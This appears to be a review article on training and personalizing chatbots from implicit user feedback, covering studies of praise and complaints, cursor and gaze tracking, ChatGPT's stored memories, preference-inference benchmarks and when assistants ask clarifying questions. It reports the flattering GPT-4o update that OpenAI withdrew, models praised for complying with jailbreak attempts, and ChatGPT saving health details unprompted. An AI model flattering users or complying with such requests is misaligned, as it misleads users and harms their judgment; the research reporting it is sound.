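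Liu and colleagues automatically detected praise and complaints in two collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat, and compared the prompts that led to them with random prompts. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic, according to an automated scorer. In some of these conversations, users praised the model for complying with an inappropriate request, which is one reason for the difference. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praise also had the lowest average quality, and many were attempts to get around a model's safety training. In WildChat they had the highest average quality, perhaps because users were praising good answers to demanding requests. A developer who rewarded all praised answers would therefore encourage different behavior depending on where the conversations came from.

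### Training on complaints

Liu and colleagues next tried to improve two small, older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had led to complaints, with or without seeing the complaint, and trained the models to imitate the new answers. For comparison, they did the same with random conversations. They also tried a simpler method that makes praised answers more likely and criticized ones less likely. GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer, more complex requests from WildBench. The table gives the results for training on WildChat.

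| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, using praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

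Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint produced the best scores on the short questions, but scores on the complex requests were much worse than when the complaint was hidden. With LMSYS data, showing the complaint helped on the short questions only for Vicuna. Mistral achieved most of its improvement by imitating GPT-4o-mini's answers to random requests, so much of the gain came from having a better model write the answers.

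Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. Training a model on answers shaped by later complaints could teach it to guess at unstated wishes instead of following the instructions closely.

### More favorable results

Jin and colleagues, working mainly at Meta, got better results from WildChat. They used GPT-4o to classify the user messages and found that 26.5 percent tried the same request again with some feedback, while 1.25 percent were praise. They then had Llama 3.1 8B revise its answers using the feedback and trained it with DPO to prefer the revisions. For requests without a follow-up, a second method generated 64 candidate answers and ranked them with a reward model that was given a summary of the user's past conversations.

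The researchers tested the trained models on conversations from 100 users, with OpenAI's o3 model as the judge. Llama's win rate against ChatGPT's original answers rose from 32.5 percent to 52.0 percent with the revisions and to 51.3 percent with the second method. Ten human participants also preferred the trained models' answers to the untrained model's 73 and 74 percent of the time.

However, rewriting answers without seeing the feedback raised the win rate to 46.3 percent, so the users' own words added less than 6 points of the nearly 20-point gain. The method also depends heavily on a reward model that filters out poor revisions. In the user-based test, the gain was 23.4 points with the filter and 2.5 without it. Jin and colleagues count feedback that conflicts with common expectations as one kind of noise in the data. Discarding such feedback could also discard the preferences of unusual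 users, although the filter does consider each user's history.

DRIFT, the method from Wang and colleagues, uses complaints because they are more common than praise. In a dataset derived from WildChat, GPT-4 had labeled 12 percent of conversations as showing dissatisfaction and 5 percent as showing satisfaction. DRIFT pairs an answer that disappointed a real user with a new answer that the model being trained generates in response to the complaint. DPO trains the model to prefer the new answer, and the improved model generates new answers for the next round.

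With this method, Qwen2.5-7B's WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7, and the 14B version's rose from 55.1 to 58.3. A rival method, which treated answers users had liked as the preferred ones, lowered the 7B model's score to 37.9. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers, the 7B model's win rate rose by 9 points, but by only 3 after correcting for answer length. Longer answers may therefore explain much of that gain.

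It's also unclear how much DRIFT depends on real dissatisfaction. Wang and colleagues tried it on another dataset, in which GPT-4 had scored the answers and no user had complained. The 7B model improved a little less than before, to 50.9, but the 14B model improved more, to 59.3. Part of the benefit probably comes from contrasting old answers with the model's newer ones.

Kleine Buening and colleagues report smaller gains from their token-by-token method. They trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for signs of feedback, and its length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate rose from 49.3 to 51.9 percent. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, the win rate still rose, but only to 50.7 percent, and performance on difficult math and coding prompts fell slightly.

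### Mouse and eye movements

Some reactions involve no words. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded 59 paid online workers during 1,336 question-and-answer sessions. With the workers' consent, a website logged the cursor's position about ten times a second and used a webcam to estimate where they were looking. The workers also gave explicit ratings or choices, so the researchers could check whether cursor and eye movements predicted those responses.

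In 695 side-by-side comparisons, reward models that used only the text predicted about 55 percent of choices, little better than guessing. Adding features such as reading time and how far the person read raised this to 64 percent. Mouse data helped more than gaze data, as accuracy fell to 61 percent without mouse data and 63 percent without gaze data. This is convenient for developers, since most computer users have a mouse and few would agree to webcam tracking. Gaze mattered more for short answers, which people can read without scrolling.

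The 64 percent figure may be too high because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful features using all the data, including comparisons they later used for testing. With every feature included, accuracy was 61 percent.

They then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers on a 10-point scale. Training on predictions that used mouse data but not gaze data improved scores by 0.35 points, compared with 0.12 for text-based predictions and 0.11 for the workers' actual choices. This doesn't show that mouse movements are more informative than choices, because the training method also used the predictions' confidence estimates, which the workers' choices lacked.

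Some people read steadily to the end, others kept returning to earlier passages, and some hardly read the answer. A system that treats long reading as approval could misjudge anyone who reads everything carefully. Chang and colleagues also warn that results like theirs could encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without consent.

### Why reactions are hard to interpret

The objection about YES or NO is unusually easy to interpret, because the instruction was in the prompt and almost anyone would agree that the model broke it. The Mumbai traveler's reaction is harder to interpret. On seeing a list of restaurants known for spicy food, the traveler might write, "Nothing spicy, please." The list was a reasonable answer to the original message, which didn't mention this preference. The assistant can use the complaint at once to write a better list for the traveler. But if a developer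 turns the exchange into a training example, the model learns that mild restaurants are a better answer to the original message, whoever sends it.

Users' moods and goals cause similar problems. A programmer who has been working on the same bug all night may reply curtly to a correct answer, and someone trying to get around a safety rule may be delighted with a harmful one. Liu and colleagues also point out that they treated every complaint as a response to the latest answer, although users sometimes complain about an earlier one. They leave open whose preferences a model should follow when users want different things.

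Silence reveals even less. Suppose 70 percent of answers satisfy the user, satisfied users say nothing 95 percent of the time, and dissatisfied users say nothing 80 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a silent user is satisfied is

0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 73 percent

The system's estimate was 70 percent before the user stayed silent, so it learned almost nothing from the silence. A change of subject is similarly ambiguous, but Kleine Buening and colleagues found that their method sometimes treated one as weak approval of the previous answer.

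People who react more often supply more of the data. Suppose 90 of a chatbot's 100 users want detailed answers and ask for more detail 5 percent of the time. The other 10 want short answers and complain about length 60 percent of the time. If each user receives one answer, the expected result is 4.5 requests for more detail and 6 complaints about length. Training on these reactions would make the answers shorter, even though 90 percent of users want detailed ones.

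Over many conversations, developers could correct for this by giving each user the same total weight, but that wouldn't help users who never react. The number of contributors also seems to matter. Jin and colleagues found that data from 1,268 users produced better results than the same amount of data from 10 users. In Chang and colleagues' study, 27 people completed 80 percent of the sessions.

Adapting a separate model to each user would avoid mixing different users' reactions. In a simulation by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a model adapted this way beat its original version more than 85 percent of the time after 50 interactions with one user. A language model played the user and judged the answers, so the reactions were probably more consistent than a real person's. The researchers warn that their method can't tell harmless feedback from a user's attempts to steer the model toward unsafe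 behavior.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of training on user reactions is the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to the flattery. Those ratings were explicit feedback, but praise in conversation can mislead a system in the same way. Cheng (2025) found that people who discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic model rated its answers higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

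In its post-mortem, OpenAI says that its automated evaluations generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it went ahead with the release.

Return visits, a form of implicit feedback, also counted in favor of the ChatGPT update. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that users in the trial were more likely to return to this version daily. After the release, OpenAI's teams concluded that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. The company went back to its March version, which Sam Altman, its chief executive, later also called too sycophantic.

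OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. The later post-mortem added that OpenAI would include sycophancy tests in its release process and block releases over behavior problems even when user trials looked good. But long-term satisfaction is hard to measure, since people may return to a chatbot because it is useful or because they have become attached to it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, but it makes frequent use a poor measure of benefit.

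In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and reported significant progress in reducing sycophancy. Some users found the new model cold. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

User reactions soon regained importance. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* cites a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Altman wanted to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, posted by ziyunli, quotes an excerpt from the Journal's article that attributes much of GPT-4o's popularity to training on users' choices between two answers. ChatGPT offered users such choices millions of times a day.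 Early versions that relied heavily on these signals had shown little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning.

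## How well do models infer preferences from past conversations?

An assistant can read a user's past conversations before it answers, without retraining or asking the user anything. In simulated tests, models find the right preferences far more often than chance but still fail about half the time. Tests based on real people's behavior are rare, and their results are weaker.

Suppose the Mumbai traveler has used the same assistant for a year. Their dislike of spicy food might appear only once, in an email they asked the assistant to shorten, which thanks a colleague for ordering a mild curry. The assistant would have to notice the remark while editing the email and connect it to a request for restaurants months later.

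Other parts of the history could mislead the assistant. If the traveler once asked it to translate a message in which a friend raved about chili crab, the message shows the friend's taste, not the traveler's. A request for a week of fiery menus might only be a test of what the assistant can do. Preferences also change, as when someone who used to ask for vegetarian recipes starts a new fitness routine and wants high-protein meals. And if the traveler comes from a region known for hot food, the assistant may rely on that stereotype instead of anything the traveler wrote.

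### A benchmark of preferences revealed in passing

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PERSONAMEM-V2*, built a benchmark that includes all of these difficulties. They used GPT-5 to generate and check the data, in five steps:

1. They wrote profiles of 1,000 imaginary people, covering such things as work, education, relationships, values and health.
2. They gave these people more than 20,000 preferences in total. Some fit a stereotype of the person's group, some run against one, and some are neutral.
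3. They turned each preference into a conversation of two to six turns in which the user is trying to do something else, such as improve an email or translate a message.
4. They joined each person's conversations into a history of up to 32,000 tokens. A longer version adds unrelated coding and math sessions, for up to 128,000 tokens.
5. They ended each history with a new request. The model either chooses among four answers or writes its own. All four answers are reasonable but only one suits this user, so guessing gets 25 percent.

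The researchers kept only about 30 percent of the questions they generated. Among other things, they threw out questions that a model could answer without the history.

The paper's abstract says frontier models score 37 to 48 percent, while its results section says GPT-5 variants score 40 to 55 percent. The 37 may come from older OpenAI models, which the researchers also tested. The upper ends, 48 and 55, conflict unless the two ranges summarize the scores differently. The results section covers both answer formats and both history lengths, so its range may include every combination, while the abstract may give averages or cover only some combinations. Jiang and colleagues don't explain the difference. GPT-5-Chat, the only model with exact scores in the text, got 45.6 percent on multiple choice and 46.2 percent on written answers, which fits both ranges. It's safe to conclude that OpenAI's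 2025 models typically got a little under half right.

Shortening the histories from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens didn't significantly improve accuracy, and the models with the strongest reasoning did best. Jiang and colleagues conclude that interpreting the clues is harder for models than handling long histories. However, the extra material in the longer histories was all code and math, which is easy to tell apart from details of someone's life. A history with 128,000 tokens of everyday conversation might be considerably harder.

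Accuracy also depended on the kind of preference. These figures combine all the models tested:

| Preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fits a stereotype of the user's group | 48.9% ± 5.7 |
| Neutral | 41.6% ± 3.3 |
| Runs against a stereotype | 33.0% ± 5.0 |
| Stays the same | 40.1% ± 2.7 |
| Changes over time | 35.4% ± 10.5 |
| Belongs to the user | 42.1% ± 4.9 |
| Belongs to someone else | 17.5% ± 11.7 |

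Models scored 16 points higher on preferences that fit a stereotype than on those that run against one. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on population priors instead of the individual's behavior. Removing questions that models could answer without the history doesn't rule out reliance on priors, because the history can also reveal a user's job, age or background, from which a model can guess. GPT-5 may also have written subtler clues for preferences that run against a stereotype, which would lower scores on them. But scores on neutral preferences fall in between, as one would expect if priors were responsible.

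The 17.5 percent score on other people's preferences is lower than guessing would get on multiple choice. The models probably attributed the friend's taste to the user and answered accordingly, which is worse than ignoring the history. The evidence on changing preferences is less clear because the margin of 10.5 points is twice the size of the drop.

### Keeping a running summary

Rereading a whole history for every request is expensive, and the history keeps growing. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained a model to keep a running summary of the user. It reads the history in chunks and rewrites the summary after each one:

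M(i) = f( C(i), M(i − 1) )

answer = f( M(T), request )

Here f is the language model, C(i) is the i-th chunk, M(i) is the summary after that chunk, and T is the number of chunks. Each chunk has at most 5,000 tokens and the summary at most 2,048. The model writes the summary before it sees the request and can't reread the conversations afterward. If it leaves the mild curry out of the summary as too trivial, it will have no evidence from which to infer the preference when the traveler asks about Mumbai.

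The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on some example answers. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its final answer suited the user. Every summary update that led to the answer received the same reward, so the model could learn which details were worth keeping. The training data contained 18,000 questions about simulated people who didn't appear in the test.

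| Model | What it read | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | Full history | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B | Full history | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B | Running summary | 55.2% | 60.7% |

The small model had an advantage because it had trained on thousands of questions from the same generator as the test, and GPT-5-Chat hadn't. Copies of GPT-5-Chat also judged the written answers in both training and the test, so the small model may have learned what those judges reward. If some GPT-5 variant really reached 55 percent, the small model's lead over the best variant on multiple choice could be close to zero.

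In the fairer comparison, between the two versions of Qwen3-4B, the summary did at least as well as the full history with about one-sixteenth of the input. The model still has to read every conversation once to write the summary, so the savings come from later requests. A plain-language summary also lets users check what the system has inferred about them. One example from the paper lists an interest in cooking, a liking for riverside walks in spring and a mild pollen allergy.

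Recognizing a suitable answer was a different skill from writing one. When the researchers trained the model only on multiple-choice questions, it scored 13.1 points lower on written answers than it did with the mixed training.

### Models released in 2026

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested models newer than GPT-5 in August 2026, on a broader benchmark. Each of the benchmark's 200 users is a composite from a Meta dataset of social media activity, which pools about ten real people with similar interests and resamples their behavior. GPT-5.5 generated a personality, posts and chatbot conversations to fit each composite's activity. The histories average about 400,000 tokens across six apps.

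Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall score, 53.7 percent, when it used a coding tool to search the history. GPT-5.5 scored 53.4 percent when it read the whole history. These scores don't show how much models have improved since GPT-5, because the tasks are different. The tasks here include ranking posts, replying to friends and deciding when to leave the user alone, and there is no single chance level. Stronger models have since come out.

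The benchmark does show what a summary keeps and loses. In the version tested here, a general instruction told the model to update a text summary as it went along, with no special training. GPT-5.5 got these scores:

| Task | Full history | Text summary |
|---|---|---|
| Give a chatbot answer that suits the user | 46.6% | 57.7% |
| Follow a change in preferences | 73.1% | 79.7% |
| Serve a deeper motivation the user hasn't stated | 55.6% | 51.3% |
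| Find an old post from a vague description | 48.8% | 6.2% |

The summary helped with broad preferences and cut the average input from about 417,000 tokens to 5,300, but it was nearly useless for finding a particular post. With a summary, Gemini 3.5 Flash also gave better chatbot answers but was worse at finding old posts. An assistant may therefore need both a summary and a way to search the original conversations.

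One task checks the models' predictions against recorded behavior by having them rank 16 posts, one of which the composite user went on to engage with. Scores ranged from 25 to 35 on a scale where 100 means always ranking that post first. A random order would score about 18 if only that post earned credit, so the models predicted what these users would do next only a little better than chance.

### Predicting real decisions

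Wu (2026), in *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement*, tested a method called IRIS on decisions that real people had made. IRIS has a language model take notes on a person's messages and write a paragraph describing that person. The model uses the description to predict what the person will do next, and revises the description when the prediction is wrong. A limit on the size of each revision keeps one unusual message from changing the whole description.

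The test used r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others judge whether they were in the wrong. For each of 100 users, the model read their other posts and comments, then predicted the verdict that user had given in one case. Half the verdicts were "in the wrong", so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| What the model knew about the author | Correct verdicts |
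|---|---|
| Description from IRIS | 61% |
| Description rewritten periodically from the full history | 59% |
| Nothing | 58% |
| Description based on early messages only | 57% |
| Recent messages, unedited | 56% |

IRIS scored highest, but it correctly predicted the verdicts of only three more authors than a model given no information about the authors. With 100 authors and a single run, chance could easily produce that difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for IRIS's score alone runs from about 51 to 70 percent. Most of the improvement over guessing came from the details of the case, since some posters are more obviously at fault than others. A verdict on a stranger's quarrel also differs from a preference about a chatbot's answers, and an author's posts on other subjects may reveal little about that verdict.

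Wu got a different result in a smaller study using six historical autobiographies. The model had to choose which of two statements the author had written. It was right 94 percent of the time with unedited recent passages and 81 percent with IRIS. Wu suggests that familiar wording helps on this test, and a description can't preserve wording as well as quotations can.

### Applying a preference to something new

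*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) presents a benchmark that separates remembering a past choice from inferring the preference behind it. It covers assistants that use other software, such as booking services, and have to fill in settings the user left out. Suppose a user has booked a cheap restaurant, visited a free attraction and rented a compact car, and now wants a flight. The history doesn't mention a seat class, but the earlier choices suggest economy.

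The benchmark has 4,695 requests and 459 histories, built around five preferences such as low cost, energy saving and a favorite celebrity. The table shows GPT-5's F1 scores on requests that gave no other clue to the missing setting. Both wrong and missing values lower an F1 score. PREFINE is the researchers' own method.

| How often the right value appears in the history | GPT-5 with full history | GPT-5 with PREFINE |
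|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly | 52.7 | 82.3 |
| Once | 48.1 | 76.2 |
| Never | 21.2 | 39.9 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, also from 2025, dropped even more steeply with the full history, from 65.5 to 14.2. Newer models may score higher throughout, but drops this large suggest that a test of repeated choices can greatly overstate how well a system understands a preference.

PREFINE keeps a short description of the user, such as a tendency to choose affordable options. After each session, a language model proposes an updated description and checks it against everything the user has done so far. If that history doesn't support it, the model tries again, up to five times. Rewriting helped only with this check. On average across three smaller models, a description written without the check scored 21.5, and repeated rewriting without it lowered the score to 13.4. With the check, the score rose to 57.9.

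Models scored an average of 35.3 when given the whole conversation history and 25.7 when given only passages similar to the request, across five models. A search for flights would probably miss the passages about the restaurant and the rental car, which contain the only evidence of the user's preference.

Yoon and colleagues assembled the users from existing collections of dialogues and made sure choices supporting the preference outnumbered those against it. Real people can be less consistent. Someone might eat cheaply all year to pay for a better seat, and the benchmark would score that seat as wrong.

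### Looking inside the model

Accuracy scores don't show how a model keeps track of its user. Researchers can investigate this by training a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If the classifier can predict a fact about the user from the activations, they contain information about that fact, but this information may not affect the model's answer. To test whether it does, researchers have to intervene in the model's computation and see whether the answer changes.

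Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, did this with attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of its input. They gave the model a user's profile, switched off one head at a time, and measured how well it still predicted the reference output for that user:

head's score = loss with the head off − loss with the head on

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token. A positive score means that the model predicts the output less well without the head. Zhang and colleagues call the highest-scoring heads "preference heads" and strengthen their effect when the model writes:

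new token score = (1 + γ) × score with the heads on − γ × score with them off

The number γ sets the strength. If a token scores 2 with the heads on and 1 with them off, setting γ to 0.5 raises its score to 2.5. Tokens that the heads don't affect keep the same score.

The method had mixed results on three small open models. With Qwen2-7B, it tagged movies correctly 39 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the best of three rival methods. But it was the worst of the four at writing scholarly titles on all three models. The preference heads clearly influence what the models write, but they may not represent the user. The formula doesn't subtract a head's effect on text that has nothing to do with a particular person, so a head needed for any kind of writing would also get a high score.

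### What ChatGPT has stored about its users

Companies don't usually publish what their assistants infer about people, but users can request their own data. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained their records under European data protection law and donated them. Sixty-five of these users had saved memories in their records, 2,050 in total.

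ChatGPT had created 96 percent of these memories without a detectable request. The researchers searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember" or "store" and found them in only 84 cases. They could have missed requests phrased differently, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found that 95 percent of memories were unprompted, using a method that also allowed for misspellings and several languages. That study examined 7,051 memories from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

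Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the memories by content and found psychological information in 52 percent. Most of this information consisted of ordinary wishes, goals and preferences, but some entries were much more personal, such as one about a user's fear of failure in career decisions. About a third of the participants with memories had health information stored, although OpenAI's stated policy was not to save sensitive details unless the user asked.

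The study describes 84 percent of the memories as directly grounded in what users had said. That number measures overlap in wording. On average, 84 percent of the words in a memory also appeared somewhere in the user's messages or earlier memories. Compared with only the message that triggered the memory, the overlap was 47 percent. GPT-4o also judged whether each memory followed from the user's history:

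| Judgment | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Reasonable inference | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported | 4% |

Some of the unsupported memories may have been correct, since they came from uploaded files that the judge couldn't see. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved a memory that the user likes Nirvana. That is a sensible guess, but the user might have been making a playlist for someone else.

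A memory can also accurately record what a user said and later become misleading. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT sometimes turned a temporary complaint, such as a cough and a fever, into a lasting fact about the user. An assistant that used that memory a year later might give advice for an illness the user no longer had.

OpenAI has changed the system since the researchers collected this data, so the percentages from the two studies describe only the older system. In June 2026 it began introducing a background process that draws on many conversations to build and update the information ChatGPT stores about a user. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement, lists outdated and incorrect memories among the problems the process is meant to address. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), OpenAI contrasts the process with the older saved memories and says it can include context from ordinary conversation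 without an explicit request, so unprompted memory is part of the design.

Users can also see more of what the system has inferred. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, ChatGPT now writes a summary that users can read and update, and a related feature lists the information behind a personalized answer and lets them edit or delete it. If ChatGPT had mistaken the friend's love of chili crab for the traveler's own, the traveler could now find and correct the error, but only if they thought to look.

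## When should an assistant ask, and when should it set a known preference aside?

An assistant should ask when the answer could change what it does and the improvement would be worth the interruption. It should set a known preference aside when following it would be a mistake in the current situation. In recent tests, models asked too rarely and kept following stored preferences when they shouldn't have.

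### Guessing, asking or giving a general answer

The assistant helping the Mumbai traveler has three options. It can guess the traveler's taste and recommend either famous restaurants with fiery food or restaurants with mild food. It can ask about spice first. Or it can give a general answer, such as a list with something for most people.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose choosing with a rule from decision theory:

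net value of a question = expected value of acting after the reply − value of acting now − cost of the question

The assistant asks if the result is positive. The cost represents the user's time and effort.

Suppose the famous list is worth 10 points to someone who likes spice and 0 to someone who avoids it. The mild list is worth 4 points to the first person and 10 to the second, and the mixed list is worth 8 and 6. If the assistant asks about spice and the user answers truthfully, the assistant can choose a list worth 10 points either way.

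| Chance that the traveler avoids spice | Famous list | Mixed list | Mild list | Gain from asking, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 7.8 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 6.0 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 6.2 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

If asking a question lowers the score by 1.5 points, the assistant should ask only in the 40 percent case and act on its best guess in the other two. If asking lowers it by 3 points, perhaps because the traveler is driving, the mixed list becomes the best choice in the 40 percent case.

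Asking is more worthwhile when a wrong guess would do more harm. If spicy food would make the traveler ill, the famous list might be worth −20 to them instead of 0. With a 10 percent chance of that, the famous list's average value falls from 9 to 7. The mixed list becomes the best immediate answer at 7.8, and the gain from asking rises to 2.2. The assistant should now ask, although it is no less sure of the traveler's taste than before.

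A question is useless if no answer would change the assistant's choice. Asking which cuisine the traveler enjoys may be such a question, since people who love Indian food can still avoid spice.

This calculation treats the assistant's answer as final, but in a chat the traveler can reply, "Nothing spicy, please." Suppose that having to read and correct an unsuitable list lowers the result's value by 2 points. If the famous list has a 10 percent chance of being unsuitable, giving it first is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8, or 9.8, compared with 8.5 for asking first. The assistant should be more careful if it is booking a table with a nonrefundable deposit.

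*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) built such corrections into a similar rule. In a question-answering test where simulated users could easily correct mistakes, the assistant often calculated that asking first had no benefit. In simulated household tasks, where it couldn't count on corrections, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 percent, though it asked about five times as many questions.

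These rules depend on the model's estimates of its own uncertainty. Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the highest penalty for asking, it did worse than never asking. The models' confidence was also less accurate in medical diagnosis, where mistakes can do serious harm, than in a game of guessing animals.

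### How often models ask

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, found that over half of 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant lacked critical information. To test how models respond, they took 250 complete requests and wrote two vaguer versions of each, one that hid the user's goal and one that also removed details. GPT-5.4 asked a question in response to 1.6 percent of the requests that hid only the goal and 10.8 percent of those that also lacked details. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked less than 9 percent of the time on both versions.

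Telling a model to ask more didn't make it ask selectively. The table shows how often three versions of Qwen3.5-27B asked a question:

| Version | Goal hidden | Goal and details hidden | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Prompted to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained to ask | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

In training, a stronger model wrote alternative questions for each stage of a conversation, and a simulated user answered them. Each question earned a reward for the missing details it uncovered and for the quality of the final answers it led to. The trained model learned to tell vague requests from complete ones, although the simulated user was more cooperative than many real people. The test also counts asking as correct for every vague request, however much the question inconveniences the user. It would therefore count a question about spice as correct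 even in the 10 percent case above, where acting immediately was better.

An assistant with access to a user's history also has to recognize what it can't learn from that history. If a user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the assistant can identify the restaurant from past reservations, but not the number of people coming this time. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 130 phone tasks like this one, written for an imaginary user with 3,051 recorded activities. It labels each missing detail as either available from the history or known only to the user.

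Claude Opus 5, the best-performing of seven models, carried out 91.6 percent of the required actions, such as making a reservation, but got everything right for the user in only 47.7 percent of tasks. It asked for about 44 percent of the details that only the user knew, while the other models asked for 26 percent or less. Of the questions the models did ask, 23 to 40 percent were unnecessary because they covered things the models could have inferred, had already asked or didn't need. Adding a separate clarification step raised the success rate but also the share of unnecessary questions.

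Training can also help a model decide when to ask. In *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to search its stored profile of the user and to ask only if it found nothing relevant. On conversations where the profile was insufficient, accuracy rose from 34.7 to 68.4 percent.

### Asking the right question

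An assistant that decides to ask still has to find the right question. The October 2025 benchmark by Tsaknakis and colleagues, the source of the Mumbai example, tests this with three language models. One plays a user with hidden preferences who answers truthfully but volunteers nothing. Each turn, the second, the assistant, asks one question and then attempts the task. The third judges each attempt against all the hidden preferences, and the conversation ends when an attempt passes or the turns run out.

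The benchmark has three tasks. The first is the game of 20 Questions, in which the hidden information is an object such as a fruit or a landmark. In the second, the assistant answers a request for advice from a user with one to three hidden preferences. In the third, it summarizes a text for a user with two or three hidden preferences. The assistant can ask up to ten questions in the last two tasks.

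Tsaknakis and colleagues give the range of success as 32 to 98 percent, although individual results ran from 7 percent, for guessing a fruit without knowing the category, to 100 percent on some medical questions. Success tended to fall as the number of hidden preferences rose. These are the results for restaurant advice to travelers:

| Assistant | One preference | Two preferences | Three preferences |
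|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 30% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 37% | 20% |

The topic mattered as much as the number of preferences. With three preferences, success was 87 to 93 percent on medical care but 17 to 50 percent on shopping. Some successes may have involved luck, since the assistant gets a new attempt after every question and a good general answer can satisfy a preference the assistant never discovered. The judge, GPT-4o, was also unreliable. According to a review by three other models, it followed its instructions in 74 percent of conversations.

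All four assistants opened the Mumbai conversation with a broad question about cuisine or the kind of dining experience. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku stayed general and asked about dietary restrictions in their third question, which revealed that the traveler avoids spicy food. Qwen2.5-7B followed up on the traveler's interest in Indian food. It asked about regions of India, then dishes from Maharashtra, then festivals, and asked about dietary restrictions only in its fifth question. Mistral-7B also asked about particular dishes and regional cuisines first, and asked about dietary restrictions in its fourth question. Each follow-up followed sensibly from the previous answer, but the questions gathered more detail about one subject before covering the others at all.

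The most common errors on the advice task were losing track of a preference the assistant had already uncovered and applying it only partly in the final answer. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, found something similar in question answering. Training quickly taught models when to ask, but their final answers were much less accurate than their decisions about asking. Su and Healey attributed this gap to models misinterpreting the user's reply.

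The assistants in Tsaknakis and colleagues' benchmark were small or old even when it came out, so current models would probably score higher. But newer models still have trouble with shopping. In the shopping conversations of *Beyond expert users* (2026), no model uncovered more than 54 percent of a simulated user's preferences, and a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm something they had already said clearly. The paper also points out that shoppers may have no preference about a technical feature until someone explains it. Asking these shoppers which feature they want would achieve little, yet none of the models explained a feature without prompting.

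### Rewarding a model for learning about its user

Ordinary RLHF gives a model little reason to ask good questions early, because the benefit appears only later in the conversation. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, added a reward for each turn that improves the model's picture of the user:

curiosity reward = p(true user type after the turn) − p(true user type before the turn)

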